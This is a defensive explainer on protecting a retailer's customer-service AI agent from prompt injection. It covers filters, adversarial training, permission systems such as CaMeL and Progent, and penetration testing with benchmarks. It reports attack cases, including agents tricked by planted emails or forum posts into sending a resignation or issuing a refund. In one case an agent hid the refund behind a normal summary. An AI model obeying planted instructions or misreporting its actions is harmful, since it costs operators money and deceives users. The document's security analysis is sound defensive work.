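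Contracts are an even harder case because they consist largely of obligations and exceptions. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested eleven filters on contracts with hidden instructions meant to influence a language model's review, and found none usable. Some flagged nearly every contract, while the Prompt Guard models flagged almost none. A filter's score for a tampered contract depended strongly on its score for the original, which suggests that the filter was reacting mainly to the legal language. The best-scoring filter, which Horizon Labs had trained to find injections in documents, detected that a contract had been edited but could not determine whether the edit was hostile.

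None of the eleven filters was clearly better than a simple search for suspicious phrases. When the researchers changed the topic of the question under review, three filters' AUC scores shifted by 0.13 to 0.40, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5. The retailer's warranties, supplier agreements and terms of sale are written in much the same language as contracts, though its chat messages have little in common with them.

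A filter might do better if it also received the conversation and the operator's instructions. Google's researchers considered this in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* and judged that neither was particularly relevant to recognising an injection. They were studying attacks that use tool calls to send private information to the attacker, and they regarded these attacks as having a clear and concrete goal. Their judgement is reasonable for data theft, because a genuine kettle manual has no need to mention sending a customer's address to a stranger. A filter could recognise such a sentence as suspicious without knowing what the customer had asked.

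An injection that seeks an undeserved refund is different, because legitimate manuals and customers often mention refunds. To detect it, a filter would need the retailer's policy, the order date and the source of the document. If the retailer can provide all that in a reliable form, ordinary software can check the refund directly, and the manual's wording no longer matters much. Filters should therefore protect the retailer better against theft of customer data than against improper refunds, although none of these studies compared the two.

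### The case for keeping a filter

Nasr and colleagues call detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a wider defence, and accept that they are relatively easy to deploy and can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. PIGuard's record against AgentDojo's fixed attacks supports this. A filter may stop an attacker who copies a well-known injection from the internet and doesn't try to improve it.

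Such attackers may well be the majority, since most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the open web followed a few dozen templates. A vendor can train a filter to recognise those templates, and it will then stop most of the injections a web-reading agent is likely to encounter at present. A filter also forces a persistent attacker to make more attempts, and each blocked attempt leaves a record that the operator can look for. Small classifiers are also fast enough to use in practice.

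The main drawback of filters is that they also block legitimate work. In tests by Ma and colleagues, PIGuard cut the completion rate by roughly a third to a half, and few operators would accept that to stop attacks that may be rare. Prompt Guard barely lowered the rate but stopped few attacks. Further training on the operator's own documents might improve this trade-off. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that a low false positive rate requires a classifier trained narrowly on prompt injection, and Meta gives similar advice for attacks specific to one application.

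A filter's value also depends on what the attacker stands to gain. A visitor who wants an undeserved £40 refund may give up after a few refusals, so a cheap filter could save more money than it costs. Someone who hopes to copy the whole customer database has good reason to make a thousand attempts and to use a language model to write them.

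## How far do better models and tighter permissions reduce the risk?

Filters check text before the agent's model reads it. Developers can also train the model to ignore instructions planted in a document or web page, and operators can restrict what the agent can do if an attacker fools it anyway. Training brought attack success rates down in 2026, but an attacker who keeps trying still succeeds in some settings. Restricting the agent's tools can rule out a particular harm completely if the operator can define that harm in advance.

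### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

Developers train models to resist injection by giving them ordinary tasks in which a document or tool result contains a hostile instruction, and rewarding them for carrying on with the user's task. How well this works depends on the attacks the model practises against. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers optimised attacks against models trained with two early methods, StruQ and SecAlign, whose developers had reported attack success near zero. The attacks succeeded in at least 80% of cases against StruQ, and in 46% of cases on one test and 88% on another against SecAlign. Nasr and colleagues later had similar success against a newer model trained this way.

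OpenAI now uses a language model to produce the practice attacks for the agent in its Atlas web browser, as *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes. The attacking model learns from its successes and failures. Before it settles on an attack, it can try a draft in a simulator, which returns a full record of how the browser agent would reason and act. It then revises the draft and tries again. Outsiders can't see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find new kinds of attack before they do.

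Some of the attacks it found led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on it, the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the model against such attacks and gave it to all Atlas users.

Automated attackers also seem to succeed far more often than people do. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.1, the company's automated attacker, GPT-Red, produced a successful indirect injection in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Relying on the human testers alone would have made the model look much safer than it was.

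### Results for 2026 models

In figures that OpenAI published on 3 August, GPT-Red's direct attacks on the model GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time, and slightly less often against two sister models. In October OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so about one indirect attack in 35 still succeeded (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If OpenAI's tests were comparable, the success rate of indirect attacks fell by about a quarter in two months.

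TechRepublic points out that these percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach. The very low direct rate is also of limited use to a shop, because OpenAI counts only attempts to override higher-priority instructions, which excludes a false claim about a broken kettle.

Results published by Anthropic show that the success of prompt injection depends greatly on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that all 200 injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, failed in a restricted coding environment, even without additional safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

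If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 30 tries. The success rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6%, so some of the test cases must have been much harder than others. Narisetty and colleagues cite a similar pattern for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 in what they describe as coding environments, where the rate rose from 4.7% after one attempt to 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100. An operator who compares models on their single-attempt rates could therefore badly underestimate what a persistent visitor can do.

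Anthropic's newer models appear to do better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September reports that Claude Fable 5.1 was the company's most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection. Anthropic tested it in coding, tool use, computer use and web browsing. The tests reproduced a safeguard that customers also have, in which a classifier can block a request and pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer instead. The results therefore apply to the model combined with this safeguard, and a company using the model without it might get different results. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1, as it announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

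Of the four settings, tool use is the closest to the retailer's, because the retailer's agent calls a few defined tools and doesn't click around a screen. But Anthropic's tests cover third parties who plant text in what the agent reads, not customers who lie.

Public evidence on Google's models is thinner. VentureBeat found that Google's documentation for Gemini 3 reported only improvements over earlier models, which are of little use to an operator without a starting rate. The security company PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark, which uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, is the only known benchmark on which attacks against the newer Gemini 4 Carbon have succeeded. This could mean that Gemini 4 Carbon is unusually resistant, or that the other benchmarks are too easy. PromptArmor also has a commercial reason to present its own tests as the hardest.

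### What the companies expect

OpenAI wrote in its post on Atlas that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It added that the nature of prompt injection makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging". The company expects to work on the problem for years and hopes to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. Anthropic calls prevention one of its highest priorities, but warns in the Fable 5.1 card that any agent able to read private data and act for a user is exposed. It adds that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim.

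In line with that outlook, OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible, check its requests for confirmation carefully, and give it specific tasks. Specific tasks also lowered attack success in tests by Ma and colleagues. Staying logged out and checking confirmations would help even if the model had followed a planted instruction, because the agent would have less access or would have to ask the user before acting.

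OpenAI's remark about guarantees applies most clearly to whether a model will be deceived. Ordinary software can still guarantee that a deceived model cannot take certain actions, such as sending more than £50.

### Limits that hold after the model has been fooled

The ideas behind these limits date from the 1970s. Under *least privilege*, an agent gets only the data and actions that its current task requires. A *reference monitor* is a checkpoint that examines every action before it happens. Narisetty and colleagues take their requirements for a good one from a 1972 US Air Force study. The agent must be unable to bypass it, attackers must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to verify. In an agent, this checkpoint naturally belongs between the model and its tools, since nothing happens outside the conversation until a tool runs. An order lookup that returns only the logged-in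 customer's orders follows the same approach.

Developers can also label each piece of information with its source and keep the label as the agent copies or combines it. An email tool can then refuse to send to an address that came from an uploaded receipt. Narisetty and colleagues connect this to a rule that the security researcher Biba published in 1977. If the rule is applied to an agent, a program that has read untrusted data should lose the authority to approve important actions.

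The labels have to be right from the start. Most of these systems label everything in a user's message as trusted, including any hostile text the customer has copied from a website and pasted into the chat. FIDES, one such system, treats data with a missing label as trusted, so a developer who forgets to add a label can create an opening for an attack.

Human approval covers actions that no rule can decide. It works poorly if the agent asks too often, because people start approving requests without reading them. In a shop, an employee must give the approval, since a dishonest customer would simply confirm their own refund.

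### CaMeL: one model plans and another reads

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines several of these ideas. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts. A privileged model turns the user's request into a plan without seeing any untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content but has no tools. A custom interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan, records where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against the operator's policies.

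Suppose an employee of the retailer asks an agent to send a supplier the form mentioned in the supplier's last message. The privileged model writes a plan with four steps: find the message, extract the form's name, fetch that file, and email it to the supplier's address in the company's records. The quarantined model reads the message and returns a name.

If the message also contains an instruction to email the customer list to a stranger, nothing happens, because the plan has no such step and the model that read the instruction can't send email. The attacker might instead get the quarantined model to return the name of the customer list instead of the name of the form. The interpreter would then fetch the wrong file, but CaMeL also records who may read each piece of data. If the supplier isn't allowed to read the customer list, the interpreter won't send it.

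CaMeL thus guarantees that untrusted text cannot add steps to the plan or send data where the policies forbid. The second guarantee depends on the policies being complete, so if the retailer forgot to restrict the customer list, the email would go out. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares this with sandboxing, which confines a program to certain files and services. A sandbox that permits email would let through a plausible message containing stolen data, while CaMeL can check the recipient and contents of each message.

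CaMeL does not protect against false statements, which its designers explicitly left out of its goals. If the supplier's message gives a false delivery date, the quarantined model may report it accurately, and the employee will get a wrong answer even though no rule was broken. A poisoned manual could mislead the retailer's customers in the same way, however securely the agent handled its tools.

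Information can also leak indirectly. If an agent opens a web page only when a customer's balance is above a certain amount, the page's owner learns something about the balance from the visit alone. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two working leaks of this general kind against their own system. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that CaMeL's interpreter runs a version of Python, whose flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

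According to Narisetty and colleagues, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the simulated test environment, and no injection of the kinds CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. An undefended agent completed 84%, so CaMeL reduced the number of completed tasks by about one-twelfth. The models also processed nearly three times as much text with CaMeL, and a company would have to rebuild its existing agent around the interpreter.

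The loss may be larger for tasks in which a document has to determine the next action, such as dealing with a recall notice, because the privileged model can't plan for instructions it hasn't seen. CaMeL usually handles this by prompting the user for approval, which brings back the problem of people approving too readily.

A larger problem for the retailer is that CaMeL treats the user's instructions as trusted. In the shop's chat window, the privileged model would write its plan from a visitor's message, so a dishonest visitor could influence the plan directly, without manipulating the quarantined model. The retailer could instead fix the plan for each kind of request in advance and use the customer's message only for details such as an order number. This would prevent visitors from writing the plan, but the agent would handle unusual requests less well.

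### Progent: rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and uses ordinary software to check every tool call against a policy. The policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool under certain conditions. For example, a rule might allow emails only to one address. The software blocks any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted. The agent may need different permissions as it works, so the model can propose updates. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The agent has to open the email to find out that it needs permission to read other messages and post a summary to Slack, a workplace messaging service. Another email in the inbox contains a planted instruction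 to forward everything to a stranger. Because both sets of instructions arrive by email, the model that updates the policy might mistake one for the other.

Progent therefore uses a separate program, called an SMT solver, to compare the old and new policies. The solver works out whether there is any possible tool call that the new policy allows and the old one didn't. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, then a new policy P′ narrows the agent's permissions when A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that everything in the new set was already in the old one. Progent applies such changes automatically. Any other change needs approval, so between approvals the agent's permissions can only shrink or stay the same:

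A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this property *monotonic confinement*. It holds even if an attacker completely controls the model that proposes the updates.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% while largely preserving the agent's ability to do its tasks. To simulate a careless user, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions in that test. The 1.0% therefore doesn't measure the guarantee, which offers little protection when every expansion is approved. The initial policy without updates reduced the rate to 2.5%, and careful human review reduced it to zero. Only 6% of updates needed approval, which seems manageable, although the figure for a busy shop could differ from AgentDojo's.

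Progent also helped models that already had some resistance. Against Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of the attacks succeeded without it and 0.5% with it. The rate fell from 4.8% to 0.3% for a model that Meta had trained specifically against injection. Training and permissions evidently stop partly different attacks, so an operator gains from having both.

The main weakness is that the protection depends on correct rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) calls writing them by hand error-prone and warns that hostile text in a tool's result could cause an update to loosen them. The solver prevents this from happening silently, but an operator who automatically approves every expansion of permissions would still be exposed. Like CaMeL, Progent does not prevent false text in an answer. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that use only permitted actions,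 such as tricking a shopping agent into preferring the attacker's product.

They also assume an honest user. If a visitor asks the retailer's agent for someone else's order, the language model may well write a policy that allows the lookup. To prevent this, the retailer would need what Shi and colleagues call generic policies, fixed rules that the operator writes and that apply to every task.

In Progent, a call that matches none of the fixed rules passes to the policy written for the task. A fixed rule that allows refunds up to £50 therefore doesn't cover a refund of £400, which the task policy could permit. To block such refunds, the retailer would have to write a fixed rule that *forbids* refunds above £50, which no later policy can override.

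### An adaptive test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe compared seven systems of this general type in June 2026, including CaMeL and Progent. All seven control the agent's actions, and nearly all make the final decision with ordinary software. Most are weaker at keeping data confidential, especially when it can leak indirectly. Two of them, Progent and FORGE, can protect an existing agent without changes to its internal design.

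Nobody had put this whole group of systems through the kind of independent, adaptive testing that Nasr and colleagues gave the earlier defences. The researchers warn that developers had validated the systems only on static benchmarks, with attacks fixed in advance, just as they had the filters and trained models that adaptive attackers later broke. The warning is slightly too sweeping, as they later acknowledge. Progent's designers had tried some adaptive attacks, which succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time, and another group had retested Progent and CaMeL on harder tasks.

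Narisetty and colleagues ran an initial test of Progent. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to run the agent and to write Progent's policies. They took eight user tasks from each of three parts of AgentDojo (banking, Slack and office work), combined them with all the available attacks, and ran every combination three times. Their adaptive attack targeted the model that updates the policy, and presented the harmful action as necessary for the task. Progent could expand its policies during the test.

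| Tasks | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Adaptive attack success, Progent | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

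On average, the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the gentler wording meant to persuade the policy model also made the agent less likely to obey. If so, the attack's weakness may explain the result as much as the defence does. They wrote one attack by hand, whereas the researchers who broke the earlier defences used automated searches. The office tasks add nothing to the comparison, because the small model ignored the instructions planted in them even without Progent.

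The banking result is the most relevant to a refund tool. Progent cut attack success there by 90% without reducing the number of completed tasks, so the protection can't have come from stopping the agent from working. Banking was also the only group in which the adaptive attack succeeded more often than the standard one, at 3.7% compared with 1.9%. Narisetty and colleagues treat this difference as noise, but it is slightly larger than the variation they measured between runs, so a small real effect is possible.

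In the Slack and office tasks, the agent with Progent completed only about half as many tasks as the undefended agent and made about 15 times as many language model calls per task. A stronger model would probably write better policies and lose fewer tasks, as it did in Shi and colleagues' own tests with GPT-4o. The researchers say the next thing to test is an attack that uses only actions the agent is already allowed to take. LaunchSafe has an interest in this kind of defence because it is building its own products on it, but it reports the limits of its evidence plainly.

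### The retailer's agent with fixed limits

The retailer's agent has only a few tools, so the retailer can benefit from these ideas without adopting all of CaMeL or Progent. If the £50 limit and the ban on discussing other customers' orders exist only in the agent's instructions, the retailer can have the tools enforce them instead.

The refund tool now takes only an order number and a reason. It looks up the price and date in the shop's database, checks that the order belongs to the logged-in account and is less than 30 days old, and refunds the original card. An employee handles any refund above £50. The limit applies to each order's total, because a limit on each payment would allow several payments under £50 for the same kettle. Altering the price on a receipt no longer changes the refund.

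The website verifies the customer's session before the model runs, and the lookup tool accepts only that customer's identity. The email tool has no recipient field and always sends to the address on the account. The agent must also be unable to change that address, or an attacker could have it changed first and then receive the email, much as happened in the Instagram takeovers. Visitors who haven't logged in can ask about products but can't use any of these three tools.

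| Harm | New limit | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A large undeserved refund | The tool cannot pay more than £50 per order without an employee | False claims for smaller amounts, and employees who approve carelessly |
| Disclosure of a stranger's order | The tool returns only the logged-in account's orders | Access through a stolen account |
| An email from the shop to a stranger | The tool writes only to the account's own address | Misleading text sent to the real customer |
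| False advice or a fraudulent link in the chat | None of the three changes applies | The full risk, apart from what the model and filters catch |

In the first three rows, the agent can no longer cause the harm in the left-hand column, whatever someone writes to it, as long as the retailer's code is correct. This is a much stronger result than a lower attack success rate, because a visitor can make 1,000 attempts to get a stranger's address and the tool will reject every one for the same reason.

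A customer who bought a kettle can still get an undeserved £40 refund by falsely claiming that it arrived broken, because the claim will pass every check in the refund tool. The retailer can reduce this loss by asking for the kettle back, or limit it by capping automatic refunds at, say, £2,000 a day. However, a group of dishonest customers could use up that allowance and leave honest ones waiting for staff. The retailer has some experience of this kind of fraud, because shops also faced it when people handled every refund.

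A poisoned manual or product page can still affect what the agent tells people. The agent might give a customer dangerous advice about descaling a kettle, or recommend a fraudulent repair site. Fixing the recipient of the agent's emails could make this worse in one respect, because a planted message would reach the real customer from the shop's real address. The retailer could limit emails to approved templates in which the agent fills in only the order number and date, and remove links to unknown websites from the agent's replies. Those replies could still contain false statements, and to prevent them the retailer depends mostly on a well-trained model and on careful control over who can add documents to the knowledge base.

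If the agent can open any web page, it could also leak data, because a request to an outside site can contain that data. The retailer should therefore restrict the page tool to its own website, which is all the agent needs for product questions.

Under Meta's rule of thumb, an anonymous session can now run without human approval because it can't reach private data or change anything. A logged-in session still combines untrusted text, private data and the power to act, so under the rule it still needs approval or another reliable check. The possible harm is smaller, though, because the private data belongs to the customer in the conversation and the retailer has limited the money at stake.

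Some honest customers will find the new agent less helpful. Someone who received the kettle as a present has no order on their account, and a customer who has lost access to an old email address can't have a confirmation sent to a new one. These people will need help from a member of staff, as will anyone whose broken appliance cost more than £50.

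## How is a customer-facing agent penetration-tested?

The retailer has moved its refund limit and identity checks out of the agent's instructions and into the tools. It can find out whether these controls work, and what a hostile visitor can still achieve, by commissioning a *penetration test*, an authorised attempt to break into a system to find and document its weaknesses.

Guidance on testing agents is recent. OWASP's *AI security testing* sets out the steps of a test in some detail. OWASP also has a manual on red teaming, which means acting as an adversary to find weaknesses. The manual has eight phases, from planning to repair, according to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to it. OWASP was still inviting public comments on the manual in July 2026. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* deals mainly with measurement. NIST uses "hijacking" to mean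 indirect injection that makes an agent do harm. It had not settled its methods by January 2026, when it was still asking companies how they measured the security of their agents, according to MeriTalk.

### Permission, inventory and unacceptable outcomes

Much of what a tester does could be a crime without the owner's consent. The retailer therefore signs a document that names the testers, the dates, the systems they may attack and a contact to phone if something breaks. OWASP's manual puts this step in the first phase, along with setting the test's objectives and rules of engagement. The retailer can consent only for its own systems. Its agent also depends on a model vendor, an email service and a payment company, so the document should state what the testers may do to each provider's systems.

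OWASP divides an agent test into four layers: the model's reasoning, the tools, the supporting infrastructure (such as credentials and logs), and messages between agents. The retailer has only one agent, so it can skip the last layer. OWASP also recommends combining the test with ordinary application security testing, because an attacker who finds a conventional flaw in the order database can exploit it without manipulating the model.

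Next, the testers list every source of text that reaches the agent and every tool it can use. The retailer's agent reads chat messages, uploaded receipts, product pages with their reviews, and stored manuals. It also reads order records, which may contain a delivery note that a customer typed. A short inventory could easily omit this note.

A test result for one input may not hold for another. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, placed the same text either in a tool's result or in the description that tells the model what the tool does. They compared 13 models, and in 35 of the 78 pairs, the model that was safer in one position was less safe in the other. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through tool results and 74.6% through descriptions, while those on GPT-4.1 succeeded 54.9% of the time through results and 6.8%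 through descriptions. Most models varied much less. The retailer's own developers write its tool descriptions, so that weakness may not affect it, but the study is a good reason to test receipts separately from the chat window.

The retailer then decides which outcomes it can't accept. OWASP advises testers to adapt their attacks to the business and set aside those whose harm the operator would tolerate. Its example is a chatbot that quotes prices, which matters at a car dealership but would hardly matter elsewhere. Each outcome also needs its own success rate. NIST tested five attacker goals, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and the average success rate was 57%. That average could hide a low rate for the theft, which would still matter far more than a high rate for the harmless email.

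### Dummy accounts and marked data

Testers do most of their work on a copy of the service, with payments and email connected to test systems. OWASP recommends using the same model version, instructions, tools, permissions and configuration as the live service. The testers create two dummy customers, A and B, each with orders and an address. Each of B's records contains an invented string of characters that occurs nowhere else. Software can then detect a leak of B's data by searching for that string in A's chat, in outgoing email and in requests to other websites, without anyone having to interpret a conversation.

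A copy can still differ from the live service. Liu and Ming found, for example, that the same model could receive different text from a PDF depending on which company's service prepared the text. If the written permission allows it, a short final check on the live service, again with dummy accounts, would catch some of these differences.

OWASP also advises confirming that each control works in normal use before attacking it. A misconfigured lookup tool that returned no orders to anyone would pass every test for data theft.

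### Why success means an observable effect

An attack succeeds when the agent does something it shouldn't, such as calling the refund tool or disclosing a dummy record. The agent's own account of its actions is weak evidence. In a case from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a user asked an agent running on GPT-5.2 to summarise a thread on a telecom company's forum. An instruction planted in the thread led the agent to refund a non-refundable gift-card order. The agent then returned a normal summary, so a tester who read only the reply would have recorded a pass.

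The opposite mistake is also possible. An agent might announce a £400 refund that the refund tool had rejected. The customer has received false information, which belongs in the report, but no money has left the shop. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) covers ten kinds of customer service but evaluates only the agent's first reply. This makes the models easy to compare but doesn't show whether any of them would have paid.

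It helps to record blocked attempts separately. *Render Before Reading* (2026) uses a strict measure, which counts only attacks that achieve the attacker's goal with the right details, and a relaxed one, which also counts attempts. If the retailer's agent requests a £400 refund and the tool blocks it, the injection worked on the model but the tool's limit prevented the refund. The retailer needs to know both, because the next tool it adds might not have such a limit.

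A test in which no attack succeeds also needs checking. In the same study, no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under the default instructions, but the researchers found in the records that the agent often put off financial actions when the request lacked details. They then instructed it to act without asking for clarification, so that inaction was less likely to be mistaken for security.

Some harms exist only in the reply, such as dangerous advice about descaling a kettle. A person has to judge these, or a second language model can judge them while people check a sample of its verdicts. *AgentDojo* avoids using a model as judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

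### Testing the channels, the tools and the filter

OWASP recommends testing single chat messages and long conversations separately, since an agent that refuses at first may comply many turns later. For a stored manual, testers should load the document through the same process that staff use, check that a realistic question retrieves the relevant passage, and only then look at what the agent does. Pasting the passage into the context window would skip the extraction and search steps, which may also fail. Testers should also delete the manual and confirm that searches no longer return its text.

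The testers can bypass the model and send requests directly to each tool. They use A's login to request B's order from the order lookup. If it returns the order, the shop has a serious flaw, however well the model behaves in conversation. A handful of such requests, including some with an expired login or none, can show whether the tools enforce access rules, which thousands of conversations could not establish. OWASP applies the same standard to document searches, which fail if they return passages the user has no right to see, even if the model leaves them out of its answer.

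Testing also needs to cover staff approval. OWASP suggests checking whether urgency, confusion or a high volume of requests leads staff to approve things they would normally reject.

Testers should test a filter both alone and inside the agent. Testing it alone is quick and measures its recall and false positive rate for each type of document, but not how much it protects the agent. Suppose a filter flags 90 of 100 test injections, and the agent without the filter follows only five of the same 100. The filter stops all five if they are among the 90 it flagged, and none if they are among the ten it missed. Testers can only find out by running the whole agent with the filter on and then off.

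Ma and colleagues had this problem with Claude Haiku 4.5. Without any defence, the model followed only 0.3% of the fixed injections, so the rate was close to zero with every defence they added, whether or not the defence did anything. An operator that tested only the complete agent could have a useless filter and not notice until it switched to a less resistant model.

Testing the whole agent also shows whether the filter receives the text. If the model's vendor extracts the text from a PDF, the filter may not receive it. OWASP tells testers to send attacks through the system's normal interface with its filters on, and to send harmless inputs to see what the filters block by mistake.

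### Logs, report and retest

For each run, the testers record the version of the model and its instructions, the channel, the filter's result, every tool call with its inputs, and the state of the database before and after. They compare this record with the shop's own logs, and OWASP says they should also check whether a manipulated agent can suppress or alter log entries. They also note whether an alert went off. Under OWASP's guidance, an operator may accept a successful attack if an alert would let staff limit the harm in time. An alert might let staff stop a refund that takes a day to process, but not an email that is sent immediately.

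The test report includes steps to reproduce each finding and how often it occurred, since a model's answers vary. When NIST repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. OWASP also wants the report to list the channels and threats that nobody tested, and treats those gaps as findings.

After the retailer has made repairs, the testers try again. OWASP's manual recommends turning successful attacks into regression tests, which run automatically whenever the software changes. A retest should also include some new attacks, because a model that resists known attacks can still be vulnerable to others. NIST tested an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, but one that NIST and the UK AI Security Institute developed for the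 new version succeeded 81% of the time. The retailer should therefore also order a retest when it changes models, even if its own code stays the same.

### AgentDojo

Researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs released AgentDojo, the standard test suite for indirect injection, in 2024. NIST used it for the experiments above, Meta and several academic teams have measured their defences with it, and the UK government's library of AI evaluations includes it. The suite simulates four workplaces filled with dummy data. Each has a set of user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and a set of attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same workplace gives 629 security cases.

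| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

These numbers are for the first version. *SecOPD* (2026) reports 949 cases in version 1.2.1. The counts show that all 320 new cases concern office work, which now makes up 59% of the suite. An overall score from the new version therefore can't be compared directly with an older one, and a shop can learn less about payments from it than from the banking score.

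After the agent finishes a case, ordinary code inspects the environment, for example to see which payments left the simulated bank. AgentDojo reports three scores. *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking. *Utility under attack* is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The third is the attack success rate.

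The scores have to be separate because an agent that stopped working whenever it met suspicious text would have an attack success rate of zero but be of little use. Less capable models also looked safer in the original tests, partly because they often failed to complete the attacker's task after being fooled. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo also gives the agent each of the attacker's goals as an ordinary request, to check that the goal is achievable.

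Wang and colleagues warn that test suites with static tasks and ready-made attacks can create a "false sense of security". AgentDojo was designed to be easy to extend, and its first attacks were not meant to be permanent. NIST, for example, added attack goals that involved stealing a whole database and sending personalised phishing emails.

The suite has no shop, so the retailer would have to build one. The *Poster Archive* of AI Village, which organises AI events at the DEF CON conference, describes Red Hat software that automates part of this work. From one policy document for a customer-service agent, the software extracted 27 risks and generated 31 test scenarios, in formats for AgentDojo and another testing tool.

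### A simulated shop with dishonest customers

In AgentDojo, the user is honest and makes one request. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests the opposite situation, in which the customer is the attacker and the tools and stored data are trustworthy. Its simulated shop has 33 tools and a written policy. A language model plays a customer who can't see the policy or the tools, wants something the policy forbids, and adapts to the agent's replies. Each attack has a harmless counterpart, such as a refund that the policy allows, so that an agent can't score well by refusing everyone.

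An agent fails if it uses a forbidden tool or leaves the database in the wrong state. In the basic version, failure rates ranged from 28% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 48% for Mistral Large 3, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 36%. These rates include cases where the agent resisted the attack but then refused the legitimate request that followed, so they don't measure attack success alone. When the customer first completed an unrelated, legitimate task in the same conversation, the rates rose to between 42% and 66%. A test that starts every attack in a new chat may therefore make an agent look safer than it is.

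Hashemi Rad and colleagues also tried putting fixed checks in front of the tools, which reduced the average failure rate only from 39% to 31%. These checks used only the database, the inputs to the tool call and earlier tool results, so they could miss violations that were evident only from the conversation. The retailer also relies on fixed checks, but its limits depend on the order's owner, age and price, all of which are in its database. Still, the result suggests that fixed checks may not cover every rule in a shop's policy.

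### Fixed suites, automated attackers and people

| Kind of test | What it finds | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed suite | Known weaknesses, and old ones that return after an update | Attacks designed for this agent | Little per run, but days of work to adapt it |
| Automated adaptive test | Variants that get past the current defences | Faults that its scoring does not cover | Many runs of the agent, and a second model to write attacks |
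| Human testers | Unexpected combinations of features, and mistakes in permissions | Rare failures that take thousands of attempts | Days or weeks of skilled work |

A fixed suite of attacks is the only one of these methods that an operator can easily run after every change. But its attacks become outdated, and the published ones may be the weakest. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against each model. Attacks developed against the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true.

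Gray Swan, which hosted the contest, released the scenarios and judging system along with 95 attacks that succeeded on an open model. It considered those attacks safe to publish because none worked on any of the closed commercial models. A retailer whose agent runs on one of those closed models would therefore learn almost nothing by replaying them. Gray Swan plans to update the benchmark every quarter through further contests.

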